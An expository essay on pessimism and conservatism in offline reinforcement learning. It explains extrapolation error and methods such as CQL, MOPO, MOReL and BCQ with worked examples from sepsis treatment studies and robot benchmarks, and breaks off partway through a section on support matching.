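# Pessimism and conservatism in offline reinforcement learning as a template for cautious agents

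## Learning to act from a fixed record

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a series of decisions that earn as much reward as possible. The agent usually learns by acting, observing what follows, and adjusting. In offline reinforcement learning, it must instead learn how to act only from a fixed set of recorded decisions and outcomes. This approach appeals to researchers in medicine and robotics, where experiments are expensive or dangerous.

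Intensive care offers an example. Patients in septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection, normally get the drug norepinephrine first, and doctors differ widely on when to add a second drug, vasopressin. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) learned a rule for that decision from the records of 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. They then compared the rule with doctors' decisions for 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals. The rule called for vasopressin in 87% of those patients, while the doctors had given it to 31%. Treatment that matched the rule was associated with lower odds of dying in hospital (an adjusted odds ratio of 0.81), but the study did not use the rule to treat anyone. In *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) point out that a model trained this way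 has no data on what would have happened under a different decision, and that the data omit things that affect both treatment and survival, such as antibiotics and control of the source of infection.

The rule may well be right, but much of its advice is for patients whom doctors treated differently, and there tends to be the least evidence where the advice differs most from practice. Offline reinforcement learning usually handles this problem with caution, by making the agent avoid actions that rarely appear in the record. A general-purpose AI assistant answers questions, writes code and operates software in a world that keeps changing. Whether it should treat unfamiliar actions the same way depends on what goes wrong without this caution.

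### States, actions and values

The *state* is what the agent can observe when it decides. In the vasopressin study it consisted of 14 measurements for each hour of a patient's stay. The *action* was to start vasopressin or not. The *reward* was an hourly number that combined survival with blood pressure, norepinephrine dose, blood lactate and a score for organ failure. Murray and colleagues give two of the weights, minus 20 for a death and plus 1 for a reduction in the norepinephrine dose. A *policy*, written $\pi$, gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of each action. The *behaviour policy* is the policy that produced the data, which here was the combined habits of the doctors.

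An agent should care about later rewards as well as the next one, so researchers add them up into a discounted *return*:

$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The vasopressin study set it to 0.99, so that a reward 120 hours away counted for about 30% of an immediate one. At 0.95 it would count for about 0.2%. When Kalimouttou and colleagues repeated the analysis at 0.95, the association with survival weakened and its confidence interval included the value for no effect.

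The *Q-value* $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the return that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ from then on. With correct Q-values for the best policy, deciding would be easy, since the agent would only have to pick the action with the highest value. The work lies in estimating them. A standard method, Q-learning, goes through recorded steps one at a time. Each step consists of a state $s$, the action $a$ taken there, the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$, and the method applies the Bellman update:

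$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The formula sets the new estimate for the recorded action to the reward that followed it plus the discounted value of the best action available in the next state. In practice, the algorithm moves the old estimate only part of the way towards this target. The next state's value is itself an estimate, so the method updates one estimate using another, which is called bootstrapping. The formula does not depend on who chose the action $a$ or why, so in principle an agent can learn the best policy from anybody's data. But the proof assumes that every possible step appears in the data again and again, which is far from true of a hospital archive.

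### How the error arises

For a recorded hour in which a doctor held off on vasopressin, the record supplies the reward and the next state, but not the last term of the update. That term includes a maximum over every action available in the next state, so the algorithm needs a Q-value even for actions that no doctor took in such a state. If it keeps its Q-values in a table, the value for an untried action is whatever the programmer entered at the start. If it uses a neural network, the network generalises from the tried actions, and its value for an untried one depends on how it happened to fit them.

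In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named the resulting mistake extrapolation error. The most obvious cause is missing data. Sparse data can also cause it. If only two patients received a treatment and both recovered, the treatment's estimated failure rate is zero. A third cause is that a network trained on the whole record fits common actions at the expense of rare ones, which the new policy may favour.

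The same paper isolates the effect in a toy example with two states and two actions, A and B. Taking B in the first state earns a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. The record holds two steps of perfect play: B in the first state, which leads to the second, and A in the second state, which leads back. An older method, kernel-based reinforcement learning, values an action in one state by averaging over recorded uses of that action in similar states. Because the record holds only one use of each action, the method gives each action a single value across both states. At a discount factor of 0.9, these values are about 5.26 for B and 4.74 for A, and both are correct for the recorded steps. But the agent then prefers B in the second state, where the record contains no use of B, and abandons the perfect play it learned from. Adding more copies of the same two steps to the record would not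 change this.

In larger problems, taking the maximum makes matters worse because extrapolation errors can go in either direction, and the maximum selects estimates that are too high. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026), from another sepsis project, divides the doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs into 25 combinations. If all 25 were equally good for a patient, and the estimates had independent random errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, the highest estimate would be about two units too high on average. Real errors are larger for actions with little data, so the treatment with the highest estimate is often one that, as Pei and colleagues put it, the records cannot verify.

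The update then carries the excess backwards. An inflated value in state $s'$ raises the target for the state before it, even though the action recorded there may be common in the data, and then the target for the state before that. If every maximum added two units in an endless task with a discount factor of 0.99, the stored values would settle almost 200 units too high. (The excess $e$ solves $e = \gamma(e+2)$.) With a neural network, the values may never settle, because raising one estimate can raise neighbouring estimates, including the one that the next maximum will select.

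When an agent learning online overrates an action, it takes the action, receives a disappointing reward, and lowers its estimate. Overrating can even help, because it leads the agent to try new things. An agent learning offline cannot take the overrated action during training, so no observation contradicts the estimate, and further training on the same record only repeats it. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) makes this contrast for hospital data, explaining that classical algorithms can tolerate optimistic estimates because the agent can test them. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, describes the difference in terms of coverage, meaning how well the data represent the states and actions that a policy would visit. An online agent creates its own coverage by exploring, while an offline agent is limited to the coverage provided by the behaviour policy that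 collected the data.

### The 2019 demonstration

In a 2019 conference paper, Fujimoto and colleagues showed how severe the problem could be. They tested DDPG, then a standard algorithm for tasks with continuous actions such as motor forces, on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward by hopping forward. DDPG trains one network to estimate Q-values and another to choose the actions with the highest estimates.

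The researchers gave a DDPG learner, which never acted in the simulator during training, three different records. The first came from another DDPG agent that trained for a million steps with heavy random noise added to its actions, which made the data diverse. The second came from an agent that controlled the robot while the learner trained alongside it, both for a million steps on exactly the same data. The third held a million steps from an agent that had already mastered the task. The researchers ran each experiment with five random seeds and tested the learners every 5,000 steps, averaging over ten episodes.

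On all three records, the offline learner did much worse than the agent that had produced the data. The side-by-side experiment is the most informative because the two agents shared an algorithm and all their data, yet the offline one still did much worse in every trial. On the expert record, the learner soon began to choose actions it overrated instead of the expert's, and its value estimates diverged. The paper plots these returns as curves and gives no table of scores, so the consistency of the gap is stronger evidence than any single figure.

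A further experiment suggests that coverage was the cause. The same algorithm learned two much smaller tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm, from only 5,000 steps of random behaviour, which was enough to cover tasks of that size.

These results come from 2018 algorithms in small simulated tasks. The same paper introduced a method that stayed near the recorded actions and matched or beat the data-producing policy on every task tested. But the standard algorithms also failed beyond those tasks. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reported that existing methods, trained on a fixed record of Atari video games, did worse than the policy that produced the record. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) repeated the side-by-side experiment on 57 Atari games and again found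 that the passive learner generally failed.

An earlier paper, *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, had identified the repeated updates as a key source of the trouble. Ostrovski and colleagues tested this by replacing the passive learner's own targets with those of the active learner. The overestimation disappeared, but most of the performance gap remained. They concluded that the updates amplify the error, but that it originates in the network generalising too freely from data that hardly show the alternatives. In another experiment, the passive learner began as an exact copy of a trained agent and learned from that agent's behaviour, and its play deteriorated rapidly in all but the easiest games. More random actions in the data helped considerably, but randomness in the game itself did not, since it introduces no new actions. Inflated values are therefore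 only part of the problem, because a learner can have values of about the right size and still rank the actions in the wrong order.

### Unfamiliar actions, unfamiliar states and changed environments

The problems so far have come from unfamiliar actions in familiar states. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define the *support* of a state as the set of actions whose frequency in the data for that state exceeds some small threshold. An action outside that set is unfamiliar. Starting vasopressin in a mildly ill patient might be an example, because the archive may hold thousands of such patients but hardly any who received the drug.

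An unfamiliar state is one that appears rarely or never in the data. It may occur independently of the policy, as when a patient has a rare combination of diseases, but the policy can also produce it. A policy that starts vasopressin early in nearly everyone will soon lead to patient conditions that doctors' treatment seldom produced, and small errors compound from there. If a state is absent from the data, no action in that state has support, so a rule that allows only supported actions leaves none to choose.

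When the environment changes, the same action in the same state has different consequences. For example, bacteria acquire resistance, and a treatment that worked for ten years stops working. The state looks ordinary and the record contains many examples of the action, so a count of past cases doesn't reveal the change. More of the old data would only make the agent more confident in an outdated value.

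The standard remedies mostly address unfamiliar actions. Some methods lower the estimated value of actions that the data do not support. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* applies one such method, conservative Q-learning, to a steroid policy trained and tested on the records of 3,070 patients. Other methods impose a behaviour constraint, a rule or penalty that keeps the learned policy close to the behaviour policy. Still others subtract an uncertainty penalty that grows with the agent's estimated epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data could remove.

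### An assistant in the same terms

These terms roughly fit a general-purpose assistant built on a language model. The state is the conversation so far, including any instructions, documents and tool outputs. The action is the assistant's next output, either text or a tool call, such as a command to run a program or send an email. The policy is the model, which assigns a probability to every possible continuation. The record is the model's training text, together with example answers and human judgements of answers. The behaviour policy is the mix of people and earlier models that produced this record.

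A single action is harder to define for an assistant than in a hospital. Pei and colleagues use a language model as their policy and separate its decisions from its text generation. The model reads a patient's measurements as text and writes a short string that names one of the 25 dose combinations for the next four hours. It generates the string piece by piece, but the medical consequences depend on the dose. Since only 25 strings are valid, the researchers can compute the exact probability that the model gives to each. An assistant has no such list. Almost any paragraph it writes has new wording, even when the advice is common, while a common command, such as one that deletes a folder, may have no precedent in the current situation. Whether an action is unfamiliar therefore depends on the level at which one compares it with the record.

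Developers also do not train assistants purely offline. Many let the model generate new answers during training and reinforce those that score well. But the score often comes from a reward model trained on a fixed set of human judgements. When an answer is unlike any that people judged, its score is also an extrapolation, and generating more answers does not correct it unless people judge them.

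## The case for marking down poorly recorded actions

An agent that cannot run new trials has to act on some estimates that it cannot check. A pessimistic agent lowers each estimate, with larger reductions where there is less evidence, then picks the action with the highest adjusted score. This approach led to several of the field's best-known algorithms and has clear theoretical support, but only under certain conditions.

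### Three options

Suppose a record contains three options for the same situation. Option A succeeded at a rate of 0.60 in 400 trials, B at 0.55 in 100, and C at 0.75 in 4. A greedy learner picks C because it has the highest recorded rate. A pessimistic learner first subtracts a penalty from each rate, such as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for an option with $n$ trials.

| Option | Trials | Recorded rate | Penalty | Score |
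|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| B | 100 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| C | 4 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The pessimist therefore picks A. The penalty is illustrative, but its size is reasonable, since it is always at least two standard errors of a success rate. The choice is also not very sensitive to that size, since with a penalty of $c/\sqrt{n}$, A ranks first for any $c$ above one third. C would rank first if it had the same success rate over more than 25 trials.

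Four trials are weak evidence. An option that works half the time has a 0.25 probability of succeeding in exactly three of them, and one that works 90% of the time has a 0.29 probability. If C's true success rate is 0.50 and A's is 0.60, the greedy learner's success rate is 0.10 lower than it could be. But if C's true rate is 0.90, the pessimist's success rate is 0.30 lower than it could be, and it can't discover this because it never tries C.

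An agent that could keep learning should probably try C. Online algorithms often add the same quantity as a bonus, which here would give scores of 0.65, 0.65 and 1.25, and a few dozen trials would show whether C deserved the highest score. An offline agent has to choose without running those trials. This alone does not favour pessimism, because wrongly ignoring C is just as permanent as wrongly choosing it.

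The argument for A depends on how options come to be ranked first. Suppose the record also held 20 other options with four trials each, and each option works half the time. The chance that at least one of them succeeded in all four trials is about 72%, and a greedy learner would value that option at 1.00. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this effect spurious correlation. It is the same selection effect as with the 25 dose combinations, and it grows with the number of options that the record barely covers.

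### Why the evidence on bad options drops out

A short proof shows what the penalty achieves. Let $\hat\mu_i$ be the recorded rate of option $i$, $\mu_i$ its true rate and $b_i$ its penalty, and suppose that every true rate lies within $b_i$ of the recorded one. Let $p$ be the pessimist's choice and $*$ the best option. Then

$$\mu_p \;\ge\; \hat\mu_p - b_p \;\ge\; \hat\mu_* - b_* \;\ge\; \mu_* - 2b_*$$

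The outer steps hold because the penalties are valid error bounds, and the middle step holds because the pessimist picked the option with the highest score. The pessimist's choice is therefore worse than the best option by at most twice the best option's penalty. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, call this a folklore result and note that it holds whatever the structure of the problem.

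If A is the best of the three options, the pessimist loses at most 0.10. A greedy learner can lose as much as the penalty on the best option plus the penalty on the option it picks, which comes to 0.55 if it picks C. If C is the best option, the pessimist's bound is 1.00, which guarantees nothing because two success rates can't differ by more than 1. The bound is useful because it depends only on the penalty on the best option. Adding a thousand bad options with one lucky trial each would raise it only slightly, because all the penalties would have to be somewhat larger to be valid at once.

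Jin and colleagues proved a version of this for sequences of decisions. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, starts at the last step of a task and works backwards. At step $h$ it computes

$$\hat Q_h(s,a)=\hat{\mathbb{B}}_h\hat V_{h+1}(s,a)-\Gamma_h(s,a)$$

The first term on the right estimates the reward plus the value of the next state from the data, and $\Gamma_h$ is the penalty. The algorithm restricts the result to the range of possible returns, picks the best action in each state, and passes that action's lowered value back to the previous step, in the same way that ordinary Q-learning passes back inflated values.

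The penalty has to exceed the estimation error for every state and action at once, with high probability. If it does, the learned policy's loss relative to the best policy $\pi^*$ is at most

$$2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big]$$

This expression adds up the penalties over the $H$ steps of the task, averaged over the states and actions that $\pi^*$ would visit. In a task with finitely many states and no randomness, the penalty on a step is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of times that step appears in the data. If the best path has ten steps and each appears 100 times, the sum is $10 \times 0.1 = 1$, multiplied by a factor that depends on the size of the problem. Gaps in the data off that path don't change the sum.

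The data therefore need not come from people or programs that performed well. If they usually took bad actions but took each of the right ones often enough, the algorithm can do much better than they did. Jin and colleagues also proved that this dependence on coverage is nearly unavoidable when rewards and transitions are linear in known features. In the worst case, no algorithm can improve on it by more than a factor that grows with the number of features and steps.

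Earlier theory usually required the data to cover every state and action reasonably well. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, instead measured coverage against a single policy. For each state and action, they divided how often the best policy visits it by how often it appears in the data. The largest of these ratios is their coefficient $C^*$. For a single decision, it is one divided by the best option's share of the record. The record above has 504 trials, so $C^*$ is 1.26 if A is best and 126 if C is best. With $N$ trials in total, the pessimistic rule's loss is at most of the order of $\sqrt{C^*/N}$, which is 0.05 for A and 0.50 for C, the same as the penalties in the table. The same analysis works for any other policy, so a record that covers a merely good policy is enough for the agent to do about as well as that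 policy.

Rashidinejad and colleagues also found that imitation is better than pessimism when the agent faces only one decision and the data come mostly from an expert. If the best option makes up more than half of the record, a learner that picks the most common option has an expected loss that shrinks exponentially as data accumulate. The pessimistic rule's guaranteed bound on loss shrinks only with the inverse square root of the amount of data, and no version of the rule is optimal for every kind of record unless someone specifies the kind in advance. However, they proved that pessimism is optimal for the whole range of data, apart from logarithmic factors, when the agent faces at least two distinct situations.

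All of these guarantees require data from the same environment in which the agent will act and a penalty that bounds the error. Large neural networks do not come with such a bound, so the best-known practical algorithms use substitutes that keep the idea but lose some of the proof.

### Conservative Q-learning

One substitute avoids estimating uncertainty at all. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added two terms to the usual training loss for a Q-network, in fewer than 20 lines of code. The method, CQL, chooses the Q-function that minimises

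$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\hat\pi_\beta}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-\text{target}\big)^2\Big]$$

The squared term is the usual Bellman error, which pulls each Q-value towards its Bellman target. The first term in the large brackets lowers the values of actions drawn from $\mu$, a distribution weighted towards actions with high current Q-values. The second term raises the values of actions drawn from $\hat\pi_\beta$, the behaviour policy as it appears in the record $D$. $\alpha$ sets the strength of both bracketed terms.

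If the algorithm stores Q-values in a table, one can solve for the minimum directly:

$$Q(s,a)=\text{target}-\alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a\mid s)}{\hat\pi_\beta(a\mid s)}-1\right)$$

If the policy takes an action 50% of the time and the data contain it 5% of the time, the ratio is 10, and CQL lowers the action's value by $9\alpha$. If the policy takes an action 10% of the time and the data contain it 50% of the time, CQL raises its value by $0.8\alpha$. When the two frequencies are equal, CQL leaves the value unchanged. If the network overrates an action, the policy takes it more often, which increases the ratio and brings the action's value down.

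The formula contains proportions but no counts, and this makes CQL different from the penalty in the A, B and C example. If the record were a thousand times larger with the same proportions, the $1/\sqrt{n}$ penalty on C would fall from 0.50 to about 0.016. CQL's correction would stay the same unless someone reduced $\alpha$. (Kumar and colleagues do show that the $\alpha$ needed for their guarantee shrinks as data accumulate.)

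They also prove that, when values are stored in a table, CQL is equivalent to maximising the return estimated from the record minus a penalty for departing from the behaviour policy. Applied to A, B and C with $\alpha = 0.1$, this objective gives a policy that picks A 83% of the time, B 16% and C 1.4%, compared with 79%, 20% and 0.8% in the record. At this setting, CQL mostly reproduces the record with a slight tilt towards what worked, whereas the simple pessimist always picks A. A smaller $\alpha$ would increase the tilt, and as $\alpha$ approaches zero the policy becomes greedy and picks C.

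The main theorem about CQL gives a lower bound on the policy's value. If $\alpha$ is large enough and $\mu$ matches the policy, then with high probability CQL's estimate of that value in each state that appears in the data is no higher than the true value. The bound applies to the policy's average over actions, not to each action separately, so CQL may still overestimate actions that are common in the data. Dropping the term that raises the values of recorded actions extends the bound to every action, but makes the estimates much lower than they need to be.

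A lower bound on value does not guarantee a good policy, since a Q-function that valued every action at minus one million would satisfy it. A separate theorem therefore limits how much worse CQL's policy can be than the behaviour policy. Neither result covers the values of states missing from the data, which the policy may well reach in use. The lower-bound proof assumes that every action has some positive probability in each recorded state. Kumar and colleagues extended the proof to linear models and to a simplified mathematical treatment of neural networks, but left deep networks in general to future work.

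The bound held in tests on three records of the Hopper robot, where CQL's predicted values were 7 to 43 points below the returns its policies earned. The version without the raising term was 23 to 157 points too low. A common alternative trains several Q-networks and uses the lowest of their estimates. Even with 20 networks, its values were too high by about 2,500 to 885,000. Three records of one robot are a small sample, but the size of the difference suggests that disagreement among Q-networks is a poor measure of how wrong they are, perhaps because networks trained on the same targets make the same mistakes.

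### Penalties inside a learned simulator

A second group of methods trains neural networks on the recorded steps to predict the next state and reward, then lets the agent practise in this learned simulator. As before, the danger is that the agent finds states where the simulator predicts better outcomes than the real environment would give.

MOPO, by Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, charges the agent for entering such states. It replaces the predicted reward $\hat r$ with

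$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

where $u$ measures uncertainty about the simulator's prediction and $\lambda$ sets the price. If $u$ really bounds the simulator's error, and $\lambda$ is large enough to convert that error into lost return, then every policy earns at least as much in reality as in the penalised simulator. Yu and colleagues use this to prove a guarantee of the same form as the one for pessimistic value iteration. The learned policy does at least as well as any other policy, minus twice the total penalty that the other policy would incur.

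The version that Yu and colleagues tested does not satisfy these conditions. It trains several networks, each of which predicts a range for the next state, and sets $u$ to the largest standard deviation any of them predicts. They acknowledge that this has no theoretical guarantee, and they choose $\lambda$ by hand. The standard deviation also includes randomness in the environment. An action with highly variable effects therefore carries a penalty however often it appears in the data, even though the agent's epistemic uncertainty about it may be small.

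*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) trains four networks to predict the next state and labels a state-action pair unknown if any two of them disagree by more than a threshold. In the simulator, taking an unknown action sends the agent to an added state called HALT, which it can never leave and where it receives a large negative reward at every step. MOPO's gradual penalty lets an agent take a few risky steps and return to familiar states, whereas in MOReL a single unknown action ends the simulated attempt.

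With enough data, MOReL's remaining loss depends on the average of $\gamma^T$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $T$ is the number of steps before the best policy first needs an unknown action. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, $\gamma^T$ is about 0.90 when this happens after 10 steps and 0.007 when it happens after 500. Kidambi and colleagues proved that in the worst case no offline algorithm can do much better, because the data lack the necessary information.

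Both methods let an agent depart from the recorded behaviour where the simulator can predict what will happen. Yu and colleagues tested this with data from a simulated two-legged runner, the half-cheetah, that was learning to run, but they changed the reward to favour jumping. The best recorded attempt scored 1,809 points under the new reward. MOPO scored 4,017, and the best method that kept its policy near the recorded behaviour scored 1,070. Using the simulator without a penalty scored 2,971, so simulation explains much of the gain. In a similar test, a four-legged robot that had learned to run straight ahead had to run at a 30-degree angle. The penalty was decisive there, since MOPO scored 2,531 and the simulator without it scored 14. But a method that stayed near the recorded behaviour scored 2,333, so departing from that behaviour added little.

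### The 2020 benchmark results

Most comparisons of these methods use D4RL, a public collection of recorded data for simulated robots and other control tasks. D4RL scales scores so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. The table shows three Hopper datasets and an average over twelve datasets covering Hopper, the half-cheetah and a two-legged walker. Copying means imitating the recorded actions without using rewards. Its scores come from Yu and colleagues, and the rest come from Kidambi and colleagues.

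| Data | Copying | CQL | MOPO | MOReL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, partly trained agent | 29.0 | 86.6 | 28.0 | 95.4 |
| Hopper, an agent's training history | 11.8 | 48.6 | 67.5 | 93.6 |
| Hopper, partly trained agent and expert | 111.9 | 111.0 | 23.7 | 108.7 |
| Average of twelve datasets | 25.1 | 54.9 | 36.6 | 64.4 |

On the same twelve datasets, a standard online algorithm with no pessimism averaged 4.1. That gap is the clearest result here, and it is consistent with the failures of uncorrected learners described earlier. The ranking of the pessimistic methods is much less certain. The Hopper results overstate MOReL's advantage, since on the half-cheetah's training history it scored 40.2 against 53.1 for MOPO. Kidambi and colleagues also took their competitors' scores from other papers, and versions differ. For the partly trained Hopper agent, they give CQL 86.6, while Kumar and colleagues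 report 58.0.

CQL's largest gains came from data that mixed good and bad behaviour. Half-random, half-expert data would mislead an imitator, but in theory pessimism should help, because the data cover the expert's path well and the rest does not matter. On a Hopper dataset of this kind, CQL scored 110.5 and no rival exceeded 11.1. When a single policy had produced the data, CQL roughly matched the best earlier methods. On Atari games, it did best against its rivals when data were scarcest. With 1% of an online agent's experience of Q\*bert, CQL scored 14,012 points, while the better of two rivals without pessimism scored 384. With 10%, CQL still outscored both rivals on three of five games but lost on the other two.

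Imitation remained hard to beat on expert data, as Rashidinejad and colleagues' analysis would suggest. In the table, MOPO scores 23.7 using a dataset that includes a million steps of expert play, while imitation scores 111.9. On one of the simulated robotic hand tasks, CQL scored at best 40.3, also below imitation's 56.9.

Kidambi and colleagues further tested the theory by removing the HALT state and letting the agent train in the bare simulator. It soon matched some older offline methods, but on three of four robots its real performance could then collapse after a few hundred more updates, as it learned to exploit the simulator's errors. With HALT, performance rose almost steadily. In a second test, they compared data from a partly trained agent with the same amount of data from a random one. On a four-legged robot, MOReL's return fell from 3,663 with the partly trained agent's data to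 1,001 with the random agent's, so caution did not make up for the lack of good behaviour in the record.

### Are optimistic rules just as good?

The proofs so far show that pessimism works under certain conditions, but not that the alternatives do worse. Xiao and colleagues compared them directly in the simplest setting, a single choice among $k$ options from a fixed record, which researchers call a batch bandit. They gave each option the score

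$$\hat\mu_i+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}}$$

where $n_i$ is its number of trials. A negative $\alpha$ makes the rule pessimistic, zero makes it neutral (the greedy learner) and a positive $\alpha$ makes it optimistic. The penalty in the A, B and C example corresponds to $\alpha=-1$. For each rule, they looked for the true rates that would produce the largest expected loss, holding the numbers of trials fixed.

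All three kinds of rule are minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor, as long as $\alpha$ is not too large in either direction. That is, no rule has a substantially smaller worst-case loss. This loss scales with $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of trials for the least-tried option. Every rule does badly in some situation. For example, the pessimistic rule misses C if its true rate is 0.90, and the optimistic rule chooses C if its true rate is 0.20.

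The constants in this theorem are loose. With three options, the upper bound on the loss stays above 1 until the least-tried option has about 270 trials, and until then it is uninformative. The theorem does not show that the three rules are equally good for a record like A, B and C. But the accompanying lower bound does show that worst-case loss cannot single out pessimism when the least-tried option could have any value.

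Jin and colleagues judged pessimism more favourably than Xiao and colleagues did because the two groups used different criteria. Jin and colleagues' bound allows a large loss when the data cover the best policy poorly and only a small loss when the data cover it well. Xiao and colleagues' minimax criterion allows the same loss in both cases.

Xiao and colleagues proved that no rule for learning from a fixed record can come close to the best possible performance in every individual world, although some online algorithms do. Their proof uses two mirror-image worlds, one where the first of two options is better and one where the second is. A rule biased towards the first option errs far less often in the first world and far more often in the second. No single rule can match the correctly biased rule in both worlds. In at least one of them, the ratio of its loss to the correctly biased rule's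 loss grows without limit as data accumulate.

The rules do well on different kinds of record. Pessimism needs many trials of at least one good option. Optimism needs many trials of every option worse than some good one, so that no bad option gets a large bonus. The greedy rule needs many trials of both the good option and all the worse ones.

Pessimism's condition is easier to meet than optimism's. If chance decides which options get many trials, then with ten options, five of them well tried, pessimism has the better guarantee with probability at least 251/252. With only two options, the figure is one half. These figures compare upper bounds on the loss, but in simulations the pessimistic rule also did better in a growing share of cases as the number of options increased. Its advantage is probably even larger with real records, because doctors and engineers tend to repeat what they think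 works. Optimism does better when people have neglected the best options, perhaps out of habit or because of an early mistake.

Xiao and colleagues then proposed a criterion by which the pessimistic rule does perform better. They divide a rule's expected loss in each world by how hard it is to estimate the best option's value from the record, even for someone who already knows which option is best. They compare rules by the largest value of this ratio across worlds. This value never exceeds a constant times $\sqrt{\log N}$ for the pessimistic rule, where $N$ is the total number of trials, but it has no such limit for the greedy and optimistic rules.

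In the example, the weighting divides each learner's loss by the difficulty of the best option, which is roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$ for an option with $n$ trials. If C's true rate is 0.90, the pessimist loses 0.30, but C has only four trials and a difficulty of 0.50, so the ratio is 0.6. If C's true rate is 0.40 and A is best, the greedy learner loses only 0.20, but A's difficulty is 0.05, so the ratio is 4. By this standard, missing an excellent option that hardly anyone tried is more excusable than passing over a well-documented good one.

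That is a reasonable standard for someone who must justify each decision with the available evidence. It is less obviously right for a patient whose best documented treatment works 60% of the time. Whether C is worth the risk depends on how often barely tried options turn out to be excellent. A Bayesian learner would start with an estimate of that, but the pessimistic score doesn't include one. Pessimism is therefore best supported as a default when nobody has a trustworthy prior, there are many options, and the record contains plenty of evidence on at least one good option.

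### Practice up to 2026

The methods of 2020 are still in use, often as components. *Beyond Shallow Behavior* (2025) adds CQL's two terms to a method for training several agents together, with an adjustable weight that sets the degree of conservatism. The sepsis steroid policy mentioned earlier also uses CQL. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats MOPO, MOReL and a successor to MOPO called COMBO as variations on one design. Its framework lets researchers combine MOPO's uncertainty penalty with MOReL's pessimistic simulator and COMBO's way of updating the policy.

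Excessive pessimism has become a problem too. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026), which applies MOPO to drug dosing, notes that good uncertainty estimates and a well-chosen $\lambda$ should in theory lead only to safe improvements on the behaviour policy. In practice, MOPO often fails to reach expert performance even when the data include it, as happened on Hopper in 2020.

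Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, address the same problem in CQL's family of methods. Their method replaces the single recorded reward in the Bellman update with a run of successive rewards from the same recorded episode, so less of the value depends on estimates. This moves the learned values closer to those of the behaviour policy. That shift already keeps the agent near the data, and it reduces the underestimation that CQL's penalty can cause. They prove that the resulting policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy, and on D4RL it consistently outperformed methods that use one reward at a time.

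## The case for staying close to recorded behaviour

A pessimistic agent needs a measure of how uncertain each value estimate is, and neural networks do not readily provide one. A second approach avoids the need for this measure by improving on the recorded behaviour while staying close to it. A network can learn from the records to predict what people or programs did in each state, and a developer can check its predictions against records held back from training. The developer cannot check uncertainty estimates this way for actions that do not appear in the records.

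### Choosing among likely actions

Fujimoto and colleagues, who named extrapolation error, proposed a remedy in the same paper. In its simplest form, batch-constrained Q-learning changes only the maximum in the Bellman update:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'\,:\,(s',a')\in D} Q(s',a')$$

The maximum now covers only actions that the record $D$ contains for the next state. In the earlier two-state example, this rules out B in the second state, so the agent keeps the perfect play it learned from.

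If the environment has no randomness, and every recorded step leads either to another recorded state or to the end of the task, this rule provably finds the best policy that uses only recorded steps. That policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any recorded state. It can also beat every recorded episode by joining the good start of one to the good end of another at a state they share. The proof relies on the lack of randomness because it lets a single observation show exactly what a step does. In a random environment, the rule still allows an action that succeeded twice by luck, because that action is in the record.

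Robots rarely repeat an action exactly, so the practical version, BCQ, trains a generative model to produce actions like those in the record. In each state the model generates $n$ candidates, a second network shifts each one by at most $\Phi$ towards a higher estimated value, and BCQ takes the candidate with the highest value under a Q-network. BCQ is imitation when there is one candidate and no shift, and it becomes ordinary Q-learning when candidates and shifts are unlimited.

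In one test, the data was 100,000 steps from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and added heavy noise to its other actions. Imitation and standard reinforcement learning both did poorly on this data, but BCQ did much better than the noisy expert. On clean expert data, plain imitation did best.

### Matching support instead of frequencies

*Distribution matching* keeps the learned policy's action frequencies close to those in the data. *Support matching* lets the policy choose freely among actions that appear often enough in the data.

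Suppose a maze has ten junctions with two doors each. One door leads to the next junction, or out of the maze at the last one, and the other ends the attempt. A demonstrator who picks doors at random gets out about once in 1,024 attempts. In a record of 10,000 attempts, about 20 reach the last junction and about ten of those get out, so the record includes attempts at both doors at every junction.

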